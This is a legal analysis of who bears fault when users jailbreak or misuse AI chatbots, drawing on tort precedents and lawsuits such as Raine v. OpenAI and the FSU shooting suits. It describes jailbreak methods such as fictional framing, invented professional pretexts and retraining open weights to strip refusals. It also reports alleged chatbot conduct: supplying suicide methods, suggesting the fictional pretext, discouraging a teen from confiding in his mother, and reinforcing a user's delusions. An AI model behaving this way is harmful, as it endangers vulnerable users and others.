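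A fictional frame, like the one in Case C, takes only slightly more effort. The developer can argue that a model should be able to help a novelist. But a scene about suicide rarely needs accurate instructions, so a plaintiff could propose a model that writes the scene without them. The defence is still weak here, although a court might reduce the damages because of what the user did.

The defence becomes persuasive once the user deliberately deceives the model. In Case B, the attacker knew why the model had refused him and invented a job and a client to change its response. The model could not check his story, which might have fooled a human expert too. If he had injured himself during the break-in and sued, he would probably lose. The woman has a better claim because she deceived nobody. Her lawyers would ask how much deception the attacker needed. If he had spent days forging documents,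 the developer could plausibly argue that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped him. If a single sentence was enough, the safeguard was easy to defeat, like Nissei's guard with its three small screws.

The other extreme is a user who downloads a model and retrains it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computer. A user can then train it further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests, until it no longer refuses them. This is much closer to *Robinson* than an ordinary jailbreak is, because the user has changed the product itself. The developer also cannot see what the user does or repair the safeguard.

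Even then, the developer might lose in some states. In Arizona, a jury could find the retraining foreseeable. A plaintiff could also argue that the developer was careless to publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, knowing that users could remove the safeguards. The developer could answer that researchers and small businesses benefit from open models, and a court would have to weigh those benefits against the risk. If a company retrains the model and offers it to the public, the victim can also sue that company.

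### What the terms of use can prove

Terms of use can show that the developer told its users not to get around the safeguards. If the user read them, they also show that he knew he was breaking a rule. This is useful evidence of his fault if he sues over his own injury.

In *Hood v. Ryobi* (1999), the user lost his claim because the manufacturer had clearly prohibited what he did. Wilson Hood took the blade guards off his new saw because they stopped him from cutting a thick piece of wood. He kept working without them for about twenty minutes, until the blade flew off and severed part of his thumb. The saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against using it without the guards. Applying Maryland law, Judge Wilkinson held that Hood's own conduct had caused the injury.

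A clause in an online contract is much weaker than the warnings in *Hood*. Hood admitted that he had read the manual and most of the labels, while many people accept terms of use without opening them. American courts often refuse to enforce online terms if the website did not give users reasonable notice of them, and minors can cancel most contracts. Wilkinson also relied on how rarely people removed the guards. Hood had found only one similar accident, about fifteen years earlier, although Ryobi said it had sold thousands of the saws. A developer whose records contain many jailbreak attempts could not argue that such misuse is rare.

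The terms of use can also count against the developer. A clause that forbids users to get around safeguards is evidence that the company expected some of them to try. If the company did nothing to detect those attempts, a jury may conclude that it relied on a promise it had reason to doubt.

The woman in Case B never accepted the terms, so they cannot show that she agreed to the risk. They also don't prove that the model was reasonably safe. At most, they are evidence that the developer took one precaution and that the attacker was dishonest. If the terms require users to reimburse the developer for claims resulting from a breach, it could try to recover her damages from the attacker, but that would only help if he had money.

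Relatives who sue over a user's death did not sign the contract either, but states disagree about how far a dead person's agreements bind the family in a wrongful-death case.

### Whether the user was the only cause

Even if the attacker deceived the model and broke its terms, the developer has to show that its own conduct did not contribute to the injury. An injury can have several legal causes. The juries in *Anderson* and *Hoover* each blamed both the person who was careless with a safety device and the company that designed it badly. In *Raine*, OpenAI answered that misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part", which also allows for shared blame.

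California, where *Raine* is pending, sets a high standard for blaming the harm entirely on misuse. Under its model jury instructions, misuse counts as the sole cause only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. A common jailbreak would rarely meet that standard. Where the user commits a crime, as in Case B, the developer may also argue that the crime was a superseding cause, a later act that ends the developer's responsibility.

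Courts often leave disputes over misuse to a jury. In 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania refused to end a worker's suit over a cutting machine before trial. The maker had argued that the machine was not being used as intended, that operating it that way was highly reckless, and that the employer's modification had caused the injury.

### Copyright disputes over induced output

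Some of the first courts to hear the argument that a user was to blame for a model's output were deciding copyright cases. Their rulings are an indirect guide to injury cases, because liability for copyright infringement depends on who made or distributed a copy, and a company can infringe directly without being careless. But the judges still had to decide whether to attribute an output to the person who wrote the prompt or to the company that ran the model.

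The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, citing examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages from its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI told the federal court in New York that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It alleged that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that violated the terms of use. The newspaper's lawyer replied that the Times had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying. On 4 April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main claims to proceed, including the claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. He did not decide whether the prompts were improper.

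"Hack" was a strong word for typing prompts into a chatbot. OpenAI's point about the number of attempts is more serious, because an output that appears only after thousands of tries may be weak evidence of what ordinary users receive. However, a large service can still produce many such outputs. If a request produces a copied passage once in 10,000 attempts and users make it a million times, it will produce about 100 copied passages. OpenAI had also described such copying in January 2024 as a "rare bug" that it was working to eliminate, so it could hardly call the output unforeseeable.

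GEMA, a German organisation that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine songwriters. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple questions. OpenAI argued that the lyrics would not have appeared without the users' input. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court I rejected this argument on 11 November 2025 and said that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible", as Euronews (2025) reported.

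In the Munich copyright ruling, the court reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, while users had contributed only simple prompts, according to a translation of the court's press release in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. The ruling does not settle whether the same holds for an elaborate jailbreak, because its headnotes allow for a different result when a user provokes the output. OpenAI planned to appeal, and the judgment was not yet final when Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* described it.

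Chinese courts have divided responsibility in three different ways. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, summarise the rulings, two of which concern the Japanese superhero Ultraman. In a case before the Guangzhou Internet Court, users could get a picture of him just by including the word "Ultraman" in a prompt. On 8 February 2024 the court held that the platform itself had infringed the copyright and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan.

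Users were more involved in the Hangzhou case, where they uploaded pictures of Ultraman and trained add-ons called LoRA models, which steer an image generator towards a particular subject. On 25 September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement but had not infringed the copyright directly. It awarded 30,000 yuan, a tenth of what the copyright owner had claimed, and an appeal court upheld the ruling on 30 December 2024.

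Hogan Lovells lists the evidence against the platform, which recommended Ultraman models on its homepage and earned money from memberships. The platform said in its user agreement that it would not review uploads, and it had no clearly visible channel for complaints. It began to block infringing content only after the copyright owner sued, which the court took as proof that it could have done so earlier. The court also noted that the add-ons produced Ultraman reliably, whereas ordinary AI images are unpredictable. The users' effort therefore made the infringement easier for the platform to foresee.

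The Shanghai Jinshan District Court reached the opposite result on 3 November 2025, although the user's conduct was much the same. The user had trained and published an add-on that generated Medusa, a character from the animated series *Fights Break Sphere*. The court held the user liable for direct infringement and cleared the platform. According to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, the platform had a complaint mechanism and a user agreement with clauses protecting intellectual property, and there was no evidence that it was at fault.

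The contract helped the Shanghai platform because it was one of several signs of reasonable care, while the Hangzhou platform's contract showed that the platform did not intend to check anything. Chinese judges can now also consult, on induced output, the Supreme People's Court's Opinions of September 2026.

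## Suicide cases in which the user is blamed

The man in Case C, who told a chatbot that his questions about self-harm were for a story, is both the user and the victim. A developer can therefore cite his own conduct in its defence. It can argue that he chose to harm himself after the model gave him a helpline number, and that he broke terms of use he had accepted.

OpenAI has raised arguments of this kind about a real user, sixteen-year-old Adam Raine. His parents' lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still at an early stage. No court has decided whether their allegations or OpenAI's answers are true.

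### The Raine family's allegations

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, and expanded their claims in October. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, their son Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and numbness, and in December he mentioned suicide. From January 2025 the chatbot allegedly gave him detailed information about methods, sometimes adding crisis resources. He attempted suicide four times between 22 March and 4 April, and told the chatbot about each attempt. He died on 11 April.

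The parents also allege that ChatGPT drew their son away from people who could have helped him. After he described a difficult talk with his mother, it replied that it was "okay—and honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and stop him, it urged him not to leave one.

Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI's own systems recorded. Its moderation software, which scores messages for signs of danger, allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age. Yet the system never ended a conversation with him, although it routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

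The family blames two changes to OpenAI's instructions for the model. From 2022, the guidelines required the model to refuse plainly when a user asked about self-harm. In May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction that the model "should not change or quit the conversation", as TIME also reported. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

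The family says OpenAI made both changes to keep users engaged. The first has a more charitable explanation, since a blunt refusal may leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. But a model can continue a conversation without explaining methods, and the 2024 instructions still prohibited enabling self-harm. If the model explained methods, as alleged, it broke both the old rule and the newer one.

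OpenAI's testing may also matter. The complaint cites the company's later documentation for GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test that used single prompts but 73.5% when testers held longer conversations. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a statement that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". This makes it difficult for the company to call such failures unforeseeable now, but the parents still have to show what it knew, or should have known, before April 2025.

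### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that had begun several years before he first used ChatGPT.

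OpenAI's misuse argument relies partly on its terms of use. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company cited its ban on using ChatGPT "for suicide or self-harm". It also cited its requirement that users under 18 have a parent's consent. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company also blamed Adam's failure to "exercise reasonable care" and other people's failure to respond to his distress. It said he had tried to circumvent the safeguards.

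Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response disturbing and said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", Gizmodo reports. OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it had given the court the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. It added on 17 December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

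The referrals are OpenAI's best evidence that it took some care, but they are also evidence that its system repeatedly detected that a user was in danger. In their complaint, the family accept that ChatGPT often suggested he reach out for help, but allege that it then carried on with the conversation. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether referring a user to help is sufficient care if the chatbot then gives him dangerous information.

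Adam's earlier illness gives OpenAI only a limited defence. The complaint itself quotes a message from him saying that he had been suicidal since he was about eleven. Under a long-standing tort rule, a defendant who injures an unusually vulnerable person is liable for the full injury, even if a healthier person would have suffered less. But the parents must still prove that ChatGPT contributed to the death, and OpenAI can use his medical history to argue that he would have died anyway.

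The terms of use are weaker evidence. A contract is unlikely to deter someone who intends to die, so a ban on using ChatGPT for suicide is a poor precaution. The age rule may even help the family, because if ChatGPT had recorded that Adam was 16, a jury could ask what OpenAI did to find out whether his parents had agreed to his using it.

### Who suggested the fictional story

OpenAI's claim that Adam circumvented its safeguards faces a particular difficulty. The family alleges that the chatbot suggested the way around them.

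According to the complaint, Adam asked a general question about suicide methods in March 2025, and ChatGPT answered it. It offered further help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and said it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked a more specific question, the model at first resisted and gave him crisis resources. He replied that he was building a character, and it answered.

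If the exchange happened this way, it still resembles a jailbreak, as Case C does. Adam may have known that the reason he gave was false, and the chatbot had offered him the honest alternative of saying that he was asking for himself.

But the word "circumvented" suggests that he got past a barrier that OpenAI meant to hold. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's instructions told the model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent. If so, a model that accepts a one-line claim about a character is following its instructions. Such a safeguard does not stop anyone who makes that claim, and OpenAI should have expected users to make it.

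The suggestion also matters to Adam's share of the blame, because it takes little determination to pick one of two explanations the chatbot has just offered. The full transcripts could weaken this point if they show that he had already used fictional pretexts in earlier chats, because he would not then have learned the method from this reply.

The family alleges that in the final conversation Adam described his real situation and ChatGPT replied, "I know what you're asking". If he did, the argument that he used a pretext to circumvent the safeguards does not apply to what ChatGPT then told him.

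### The coordinated California cases

*Raine* is now part of a coordinated California proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination places similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge, who can manage the exchange of evidence and decide shared legal questions. The lawsuits remain separate, and each plaintiff still has to prove what caused a particular injury.

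Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs requested coordination in November 2025. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026 in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which covered twelve cases. He also paused the cases and barred further challenges to the pleadings until a coordination judge took over.

The original request concerned eight cases, all about GPT-4o. Five involved deaths, and two of the dead were minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The other three were brought by adults who said that ChatGPT had caused delusions. Because the cases involve the same model, it makes sense to collect evidence about its design and testing once. The misuse defence is harder to decide jointly, because it depends on what each person typed and what the model had already written to them.

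The proceeding has grown quickly. At a hearing on 24 July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of lawsuits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits on 16 October. By 1 December, there were 33 coordinated cases before Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

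One of the new cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), his father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Mathias allegedly asked the chatbot directly whether he should kill himself. If he did, OpenAI could not blame a jailbreak without evidence that he tricked the chatbot in some other way. Unlike Adam Raine, Mathias died after California's AB 316 took effect, so the statute's ban on blaming an autonomous AI could apply if California law governs the case.

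As of 1 December 2026, no judge in the coordinated proceeding appears to have ruled on whether the claims are legally sufficient, and *Raine* appears to have no trial date. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg let a related suit over a murder-suicide continue, deciding that a parallel state case did not justify a pause. The ruling was procedural and did not find OpenAI at fault.

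### Suicide as a superseding cause

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend on causation. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, so a developer can argue that it isn't liable even if its safeguards were poor. The rule has several exceptions, some of which fit the ChatGPT cases better than others.

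California courts often start with *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A man's family alleged that the defendants had threatened and humiliated him until he killed himself. The appeals court said that a careless defendant is not liable if the person understood the act and could control it, but may be liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress can be liable without proof of such an impulse if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

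The plaintiffs in several coordinated cases allege that ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder, which could bring their claims within the exception for mental illness. They would need medical evidence that the disorder existed, that the chatbot caused it, and that it took away the person's control. A jury may see weeks of planning as evidence that the person did not act on impulse, although a psychiatrist could explain that a severely ill person can plan.

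In *Raine*, the family's lawyers say in their *News Alert* (2025) that OpenAI's changes to its guidelines turn the case from one of "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The changes alone probably do not satisfy *Tate*, because the family would have to show that OpenAI meant to cause distress, not only that it meant to change its guidelines. TIME reports that the family will have to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. Such proof would support punitive damages, but neither negligence nor strict product liability requires it.

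Four of the first eight lawsuits make another argument, based on a California criminal statute against deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide. California courts can presume that a defendant who breaks a safety statute was careless. The obstacle is the word "deliberately", because the plaintiffs have to identify a person or company with the required state of mind. Even if the chatbot's messages would show intent had a human friend written them, they do not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the user to die.

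The plaintiffs have a more basic answer to *Tate*. That case concerned distress that led to a suicide, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT also helped with the act. If a safeguard exists because some users may harm themselves, it would be odd to treat self-harm as an unexpected event that excuses a bad safeguard. Courts already reason this way when a defendant was careless precisely because someone else's wrongdoing was foreseeable.

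### Whether a developer must protect a suicidal user

Custody and professional care create another exception. Hospitals must take reasonable care to protect psychiatric patients whom they know to be at risk, because they have charge of them and can supervise them. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend this duty to counsellors who are not therapists. A 24-year-old man had killed himself after counselling by pastors, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist.

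*Nally* helps OpenAI, which can point out that ChatGPT gave more than 100 referrals when the pastors had no legal duty to give even one. But the duty at issue in *Nally* was to rescue someone from a danger the pastors had not created. A person who actively makes another's danger worse generally owes a duty of care even without a special relationship. The Raines allege that ChatGPT supplied information and discouraged their son from seeking his mother's help, which goes well beyond failing to refer him.

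OpenAI could also cite *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which a California appeals court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's songs had led a 19-year-old to kill himself. The court relied on free speech protections, but it also found that the death was not a foreseeable result of the recordings. It noted that Osbourne had made them years earlier and had no "dynamic interaction" with particular listeners. A chatbot replies to one person's messages as they arrive, so this part of the reasoning favours the families.

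*Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991) is closer to the Raines' argument. School counsellors heard that a 13-year-old girl intended to kill herself. They questioned her, she denied it, and they did not tell her father. Maryland's highest court held that counsellors who have notice of a pupil's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to prevent the suicide. Her denial did not end their duty. By the same reasoning, a user's statement that a question is for a story should not cancel months of messages to the contrary.

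The comparison is limited because the Maryland court relied on the school's special responsibility for children, and the counsellors had talked with the girl in person. OpenAI had probability scores for an enormous number of users. Some of those scores were badly wrong, since Adam's final photograph allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk despite its content. Alerting parents after every high score would also cause false alarms and occasionally put teenagers at risk from abusive parents. A court could accept these objections and still require a less burdensome precaution, such as withholding information about suicide methods from anyone whose recent messages had repeatedly raised alarms.

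### Fault when the duty was to prevent that very act

If the superseding-cause argument fails, the developer can still ask the jury to reduce the damages because of the user's own fault. Families who sue over a death usually face this argument too.

In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a woman admitted to a hospital after an overdose seriously injured herself while in its care. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that her conduct could not reduce the hospital's liability, because the staff's duty included preventing the self-damaging acts they knew she was likely to commit.

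The families can argue that a self-harm safeguard has the same purpose. In an earlier New Jersey case, *Bexiga v. Havir* (1972), the court applied similar reasoning to a product, a power press that lacked a safety device. An 18-year-old had put his hand into the press, and the court refused to let his carelessness defeat his claim against the maker.

A developer has two good replies. First, a hospital accepts a patient, knows her condition and controls her surroundings, while a chatbot company deals with a stranger typing at home. Second, almost every safety device protects people from their own mistakes, so a broad version of *Cowan* would abolish comparative fault for dangerous products. California has not gone that far. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), its Supreme Court allowed juries to reduce damages for a user's fault even in strict liability cases. Courts elsewhere have also refused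 to follow *Cowan* fully for patients outside hospital, as the Illinois Supreme Court did in *Hobart v. Shin* (1998), another suicide case.

*Cowan* should therefore carry the most weight when the developer had specific notice that a user could not protect himself, which is why the 377 flagged messages are important. On the facts given for Case C, the developer had only one conversation, so its claim to have been dealing with a stranger is much stronger.

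### Minors and people with mental illness

California courts judge a child's carelessness against what a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience would have done. Most states have a similar rule, with an exception for dangerous adult activities such as driving. Asking a chatbot for comfort or help with homework is not a dangerous adult activity, even if the terms of use require a parent's consent.

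This standard reduces a teenager's fault but does not remove it. A typical 16-year-old knows what a refusal means and can recognise a lie. OpenAI could accept the lower standard and still argue that Adam ignored repeated advice. The family would answer that the advice came from the same chatbot that allegedly discouraged him from confiding in his mother. That allegation also weakens OpenAI's attempt to blame other people for missing his distress.

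The rule for children does not apply to adults. Courts traditionally hold mentally ill adults to the ordinary standard of care when they injure someone else, but many are more lenient when deciding whether an ill person failed to protect himself. In the coordinated cases, an adult user's mental illness may therefore weaken a comparative fault defence. Tech Justice Law argues that the death of one such user, Joshua Enneking, was a foreseeable result of releasing an inadequately tested product. That argument concerns OpenAI's duty, and a jury that accepted it could still assign part of the fault to Enneking.

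### The strongest case for each side

A developer's defence would be strongest in a variant of Case C in which the user is 45 and nothing in his account history suggests a risk. He asks about self-harm, and the model refuses and gives him a helpline number. Over the next week he opens new accounts, poses as a medical editor and supplies forged page proofs. Each time the model detects signs of a personal crisis, it refers him to help again. Eventually it answers one of his questions with information that is also available in any medical library.

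His family would struggle to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. The developer had no notice of his illness, so *Cowan* would not help the family much, and under *Tate* his careful deception would suggest that he was in control of his actions. The developer could also argue that he would have found the information elsewhere. Even if the family proved a defect, a jury could assign much of the fault to him.

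A family's best case would resemble *Raine*, if the parents there can prove most of what they allege. In such a case, the user is a minor and the product has stored his age. The company's software has flagged him for months, yet the model keeps giving him information about methods. It also suggests the pretext he later uses and discourages him from turning to his family. The company can already stop conversations about other subjects. On those facts, the use is foreseeable, a safer design is available, and the argument from *Cowan* is strongest.

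The family would still have to prove causation. A boy who had been suicidal for years might have died even if he had never used the chatbot, and no transcript can directly show what he would have done. The parents' experts would have to explain what changed after he began confiding in ChatGPT. The dates of the flagged messages and his attempts would help them, although an illness worsening for other reasons could produce the same pattern.

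## Crimes and abuse committed with a model's help

The woman in Case B never used the model, so the developer has to blame the man who broke into her home. He lied to the model, chose to commit a crime and carried it out alone. The developer can argue that his crime was a superseding cause, which ended the developer's responsibility.

### When a later crime ends liability

A Kentucky case from 1910 illustrates the traditional rule. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge*, a railway tank car derailed and spilled gasoline, and a man named Duerr struck a match. The explosion injured Watson, who sued the railway. The court held that the railway could be liable if Duerr had carelessly lit a cigar, but not if he had started the fire on purpose, because a railway need not expect arson.

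The main exception applies when the risk of the later crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. This exception comes from two rules in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or permits it. Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

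Suppose a landlord leaves the lock on an entrance door broken and a burglar walks in and attacks a tenant. The attack does not excuse the landlord, because the lock is there to keep such people out. If the same burglar later runs the tenant over by accident, the landlord is not liable for that injury, because the lock is not there to prevent traffic accidents.

A safeguard against planning break-ins exists because some users will try to plan them. If the developer in Case B built the safeguard carelessly, the attack falls within the risk that made that work careless, so the superseding-cause argument is weak. The developer would do better to argue that the safeguard was reasonable.

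The developer may also argue that it owed the woman no duty, because people generally need not protect others from a risk they did not create, unless an exception such as a special relationship applies. The two sides will therefore disagree about whether the developer helped create the danger or merely failed to stop a dangerous man.

### Enabling torts

The law professor Robert Rabin named these claims in a 1999 article, *Enabling Torts*. The defendant in such a case gave someone else the means or opportunity to commit the final wrong. One of the oldest examples is negligent entrustment, which means supplying a dangerous thing to someone the supplier knows, or has reason to know, is likely to misuse it.

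In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a shop that sells a gun to a buyer it knows to be drunk can be liable to the person he shoots, even though the shooting is a crime. The buyer in that case had drunk a fifth of whiskey and most of a case of beer before he bought a rifle at K-Mart and shot his former girlfriend, leaving her paralysed.

The New York Court of Appeals took the opposite view of gun manufacturers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Relatives of people killed with handguns argued that the makers had marketed and distributed their guns so carelessly that they supplied an illegal market. The court found that the makers owed the victims no duty of care, because distributors and dealers stood between the makers and the killers, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the makers knew which distributors were supplying criminals.

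Like a gun maker, an AI developer supplies millions of people and knows nothing incriminating about most of them. But gun makers sell through dealers, while a chatbot company receives every message its users send, and its software may flag the worrying ones. Once an employee has read a flagged conversation, the company is in much the same position as the K-Mart clerk facing a drunk customer. Gun sellers, unlike AI developers, also have a 2005 federal statute that blocks most suits over crimes committed with their guns, with an exception for negligent entrustment.

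### Public information, tailored help and open accounts

Victims of crime can accuse a developer of different kinds of fault. The attacker in Case B might have asked only how burglars usually get into houses, which many crime-prevention leaflets explain. He might instead have described the woman's home and her evening routine, and received a plan that fitted both. Or the woman might have found out what he was doing and written to the developer, and the developer might still have left his account open.

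If the model only repeated public information, actual cause is hard to prove, since the attacker could have found the information elsewhere. Breach is also hard to prove, because a model that refuses such questions fails many worried homeowners for each burglar it obstructs. Public availability doesn't fully answer the claim, though, because some people would not have looked any further, and the developer's intentions can also matter. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed it. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book, and a chatbot company is unlikely to make a similar concession.

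Tailored help is harder to excuse because the model supplies part of the plan. Encouragement can also create a risk. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, reasoning that the station's contest had created the danger and that the teenagers' recklessness was foreseeable.

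When a company leaves an account open after a warning, its staff have either decided to do so or failed to decide. The claim then depends much more on what they knew about the user than on how well the model handled his prompts.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, shot two people dead on campus and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of those killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in Florida on 10 May 2026. Two wounded bystanders filed their own suits in July, and another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

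Some of the alleged help was general. According to the complaint in *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), ChatGPT identified guns and ammunition from photographs that Ikner uploaded, told him that the Glock had no safety, and explained how to load and operate a shotgun. A new gun owner might ask the same questions and would find the answers in a manual. Fortune (2026) reports a more specific allegation from prosecutors, that ChatGPT advised him on the place and time of day that would allow for the most potential victims.

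OpenAI denied wrongdoing, saying publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers available in public sources and did not encourage him. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* agrees, arguing that the chatbot gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously come from a would-be murderer. This argument depends on his wording. A student might ask when a building is busiest to avoid a queue, but a question about the number of victims has no such innocent reading.

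Joshi also alleges that the conversations as a whole would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning an imminent attack, and that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" or alert a person who could. CyberScoop reports that she also alleges ChatGPT could recall his earlier chats. If so, a question about loading a shotgun came in a very different context from the same question in a new account.

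This argument may look stronger in hindsight than it was at the time. The Florida Phoenix, a news site, reviewed 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, about 1,000 a month from March 2024 until minutes before the shooting, according to Orlando Weekly. The alarming messages are much easier to pick out for someone who knows that a shooting followed. Joshi's lawyers would need to show how a feasible system would have flagged Ikner without also flagging a very large number of harmless users.

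OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims. In September 2026 it argued in one suit that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In an October motion addressing three suits, it denied liability for the criminal use of factual information and argued that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Joshi replied that month that free speech does not protect the company. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on these motions.

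A jailbreak argument would fit badly with OpenAI's position, because if the questions looked harmless, Ikner had no need to trick the model into answering them.

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI bears responsibility for the shooting, and prosecutors demanded the company's policies on threats and on reporting crimes, as Fortune reported. OpenAI said it was not responsible. In June, the state filed its own civil suit against the company.

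### The Soelberg killing

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. He had talked with ChatGPT for hundreds of hours. In December 2025, the bank that administers his mother's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court. Later that month, Emily Lyons, the administrator of his own estate, sued OpenAI in federal court in California.

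Lyons alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. It allegedly eventually convinced him that his mother wanted to kill him. OpenAI cannot describe such statements as public information, because no reference work contains them. They are false statements that reinforced an existing delusion, and a user can get them without a jailbreak if the model agrees with whatever he already believes.

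In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss Lyons' suit, arguing that it largely duplicated the state case (Kang, 2026, *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*). On 13 April Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit. The ruling was procedural, but his reasons bear on later arguments about fault. Courthouse News quotes him as saying that whether the model encouraged violence against others in a way that caused Adams' death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm. The duty to warn may also differ, because it depends on which danger OpenAI knew or should have known about.

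Seeborg's distinction could help either side. Adams typed nothing, so OpenAI can't blame her for anything in the chats, while her son's estate has to deal with his own conduct and the special rules on suicide. But OpenAI may have had much more warning that distressed users harm themselves than that deluded users kill their relatives. If such killings were hard to foresee, Adams's estate could have the weaker claim even though she is the more sympathetic victim.

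Soelberg's illness also complicates the superseding-cause defence. The traditional rule treats a crime as a new cause because the criminal freely chose to commit it. A man who attacks because he believes his victim is about to kill him has made a choice, but he based it partly on what the chatbot allegedly told him. *Weirum* would help the plaintiffs, since the court held the radio station liable for conduct the station had stimulated.

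### Doe v. OpenAI

The clearest example of an alleged failure to act on a warning is *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco on 9 April 2026. The plaintiff alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her. She alleges that GPT-4o persuaded him that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. It then allegedly wrote dozens of reports about her character in clinical language, including one that rated his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. He allegedly sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

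According to the complaint, OpenAI took these steps:

- On 28 August 2025 it closed his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", and rejected his appeal the same day.
- On 29 August it told him that closing the account had been a mistake, and restored his access.
- On 13 November Doe wrote to the company, named him as her stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban.
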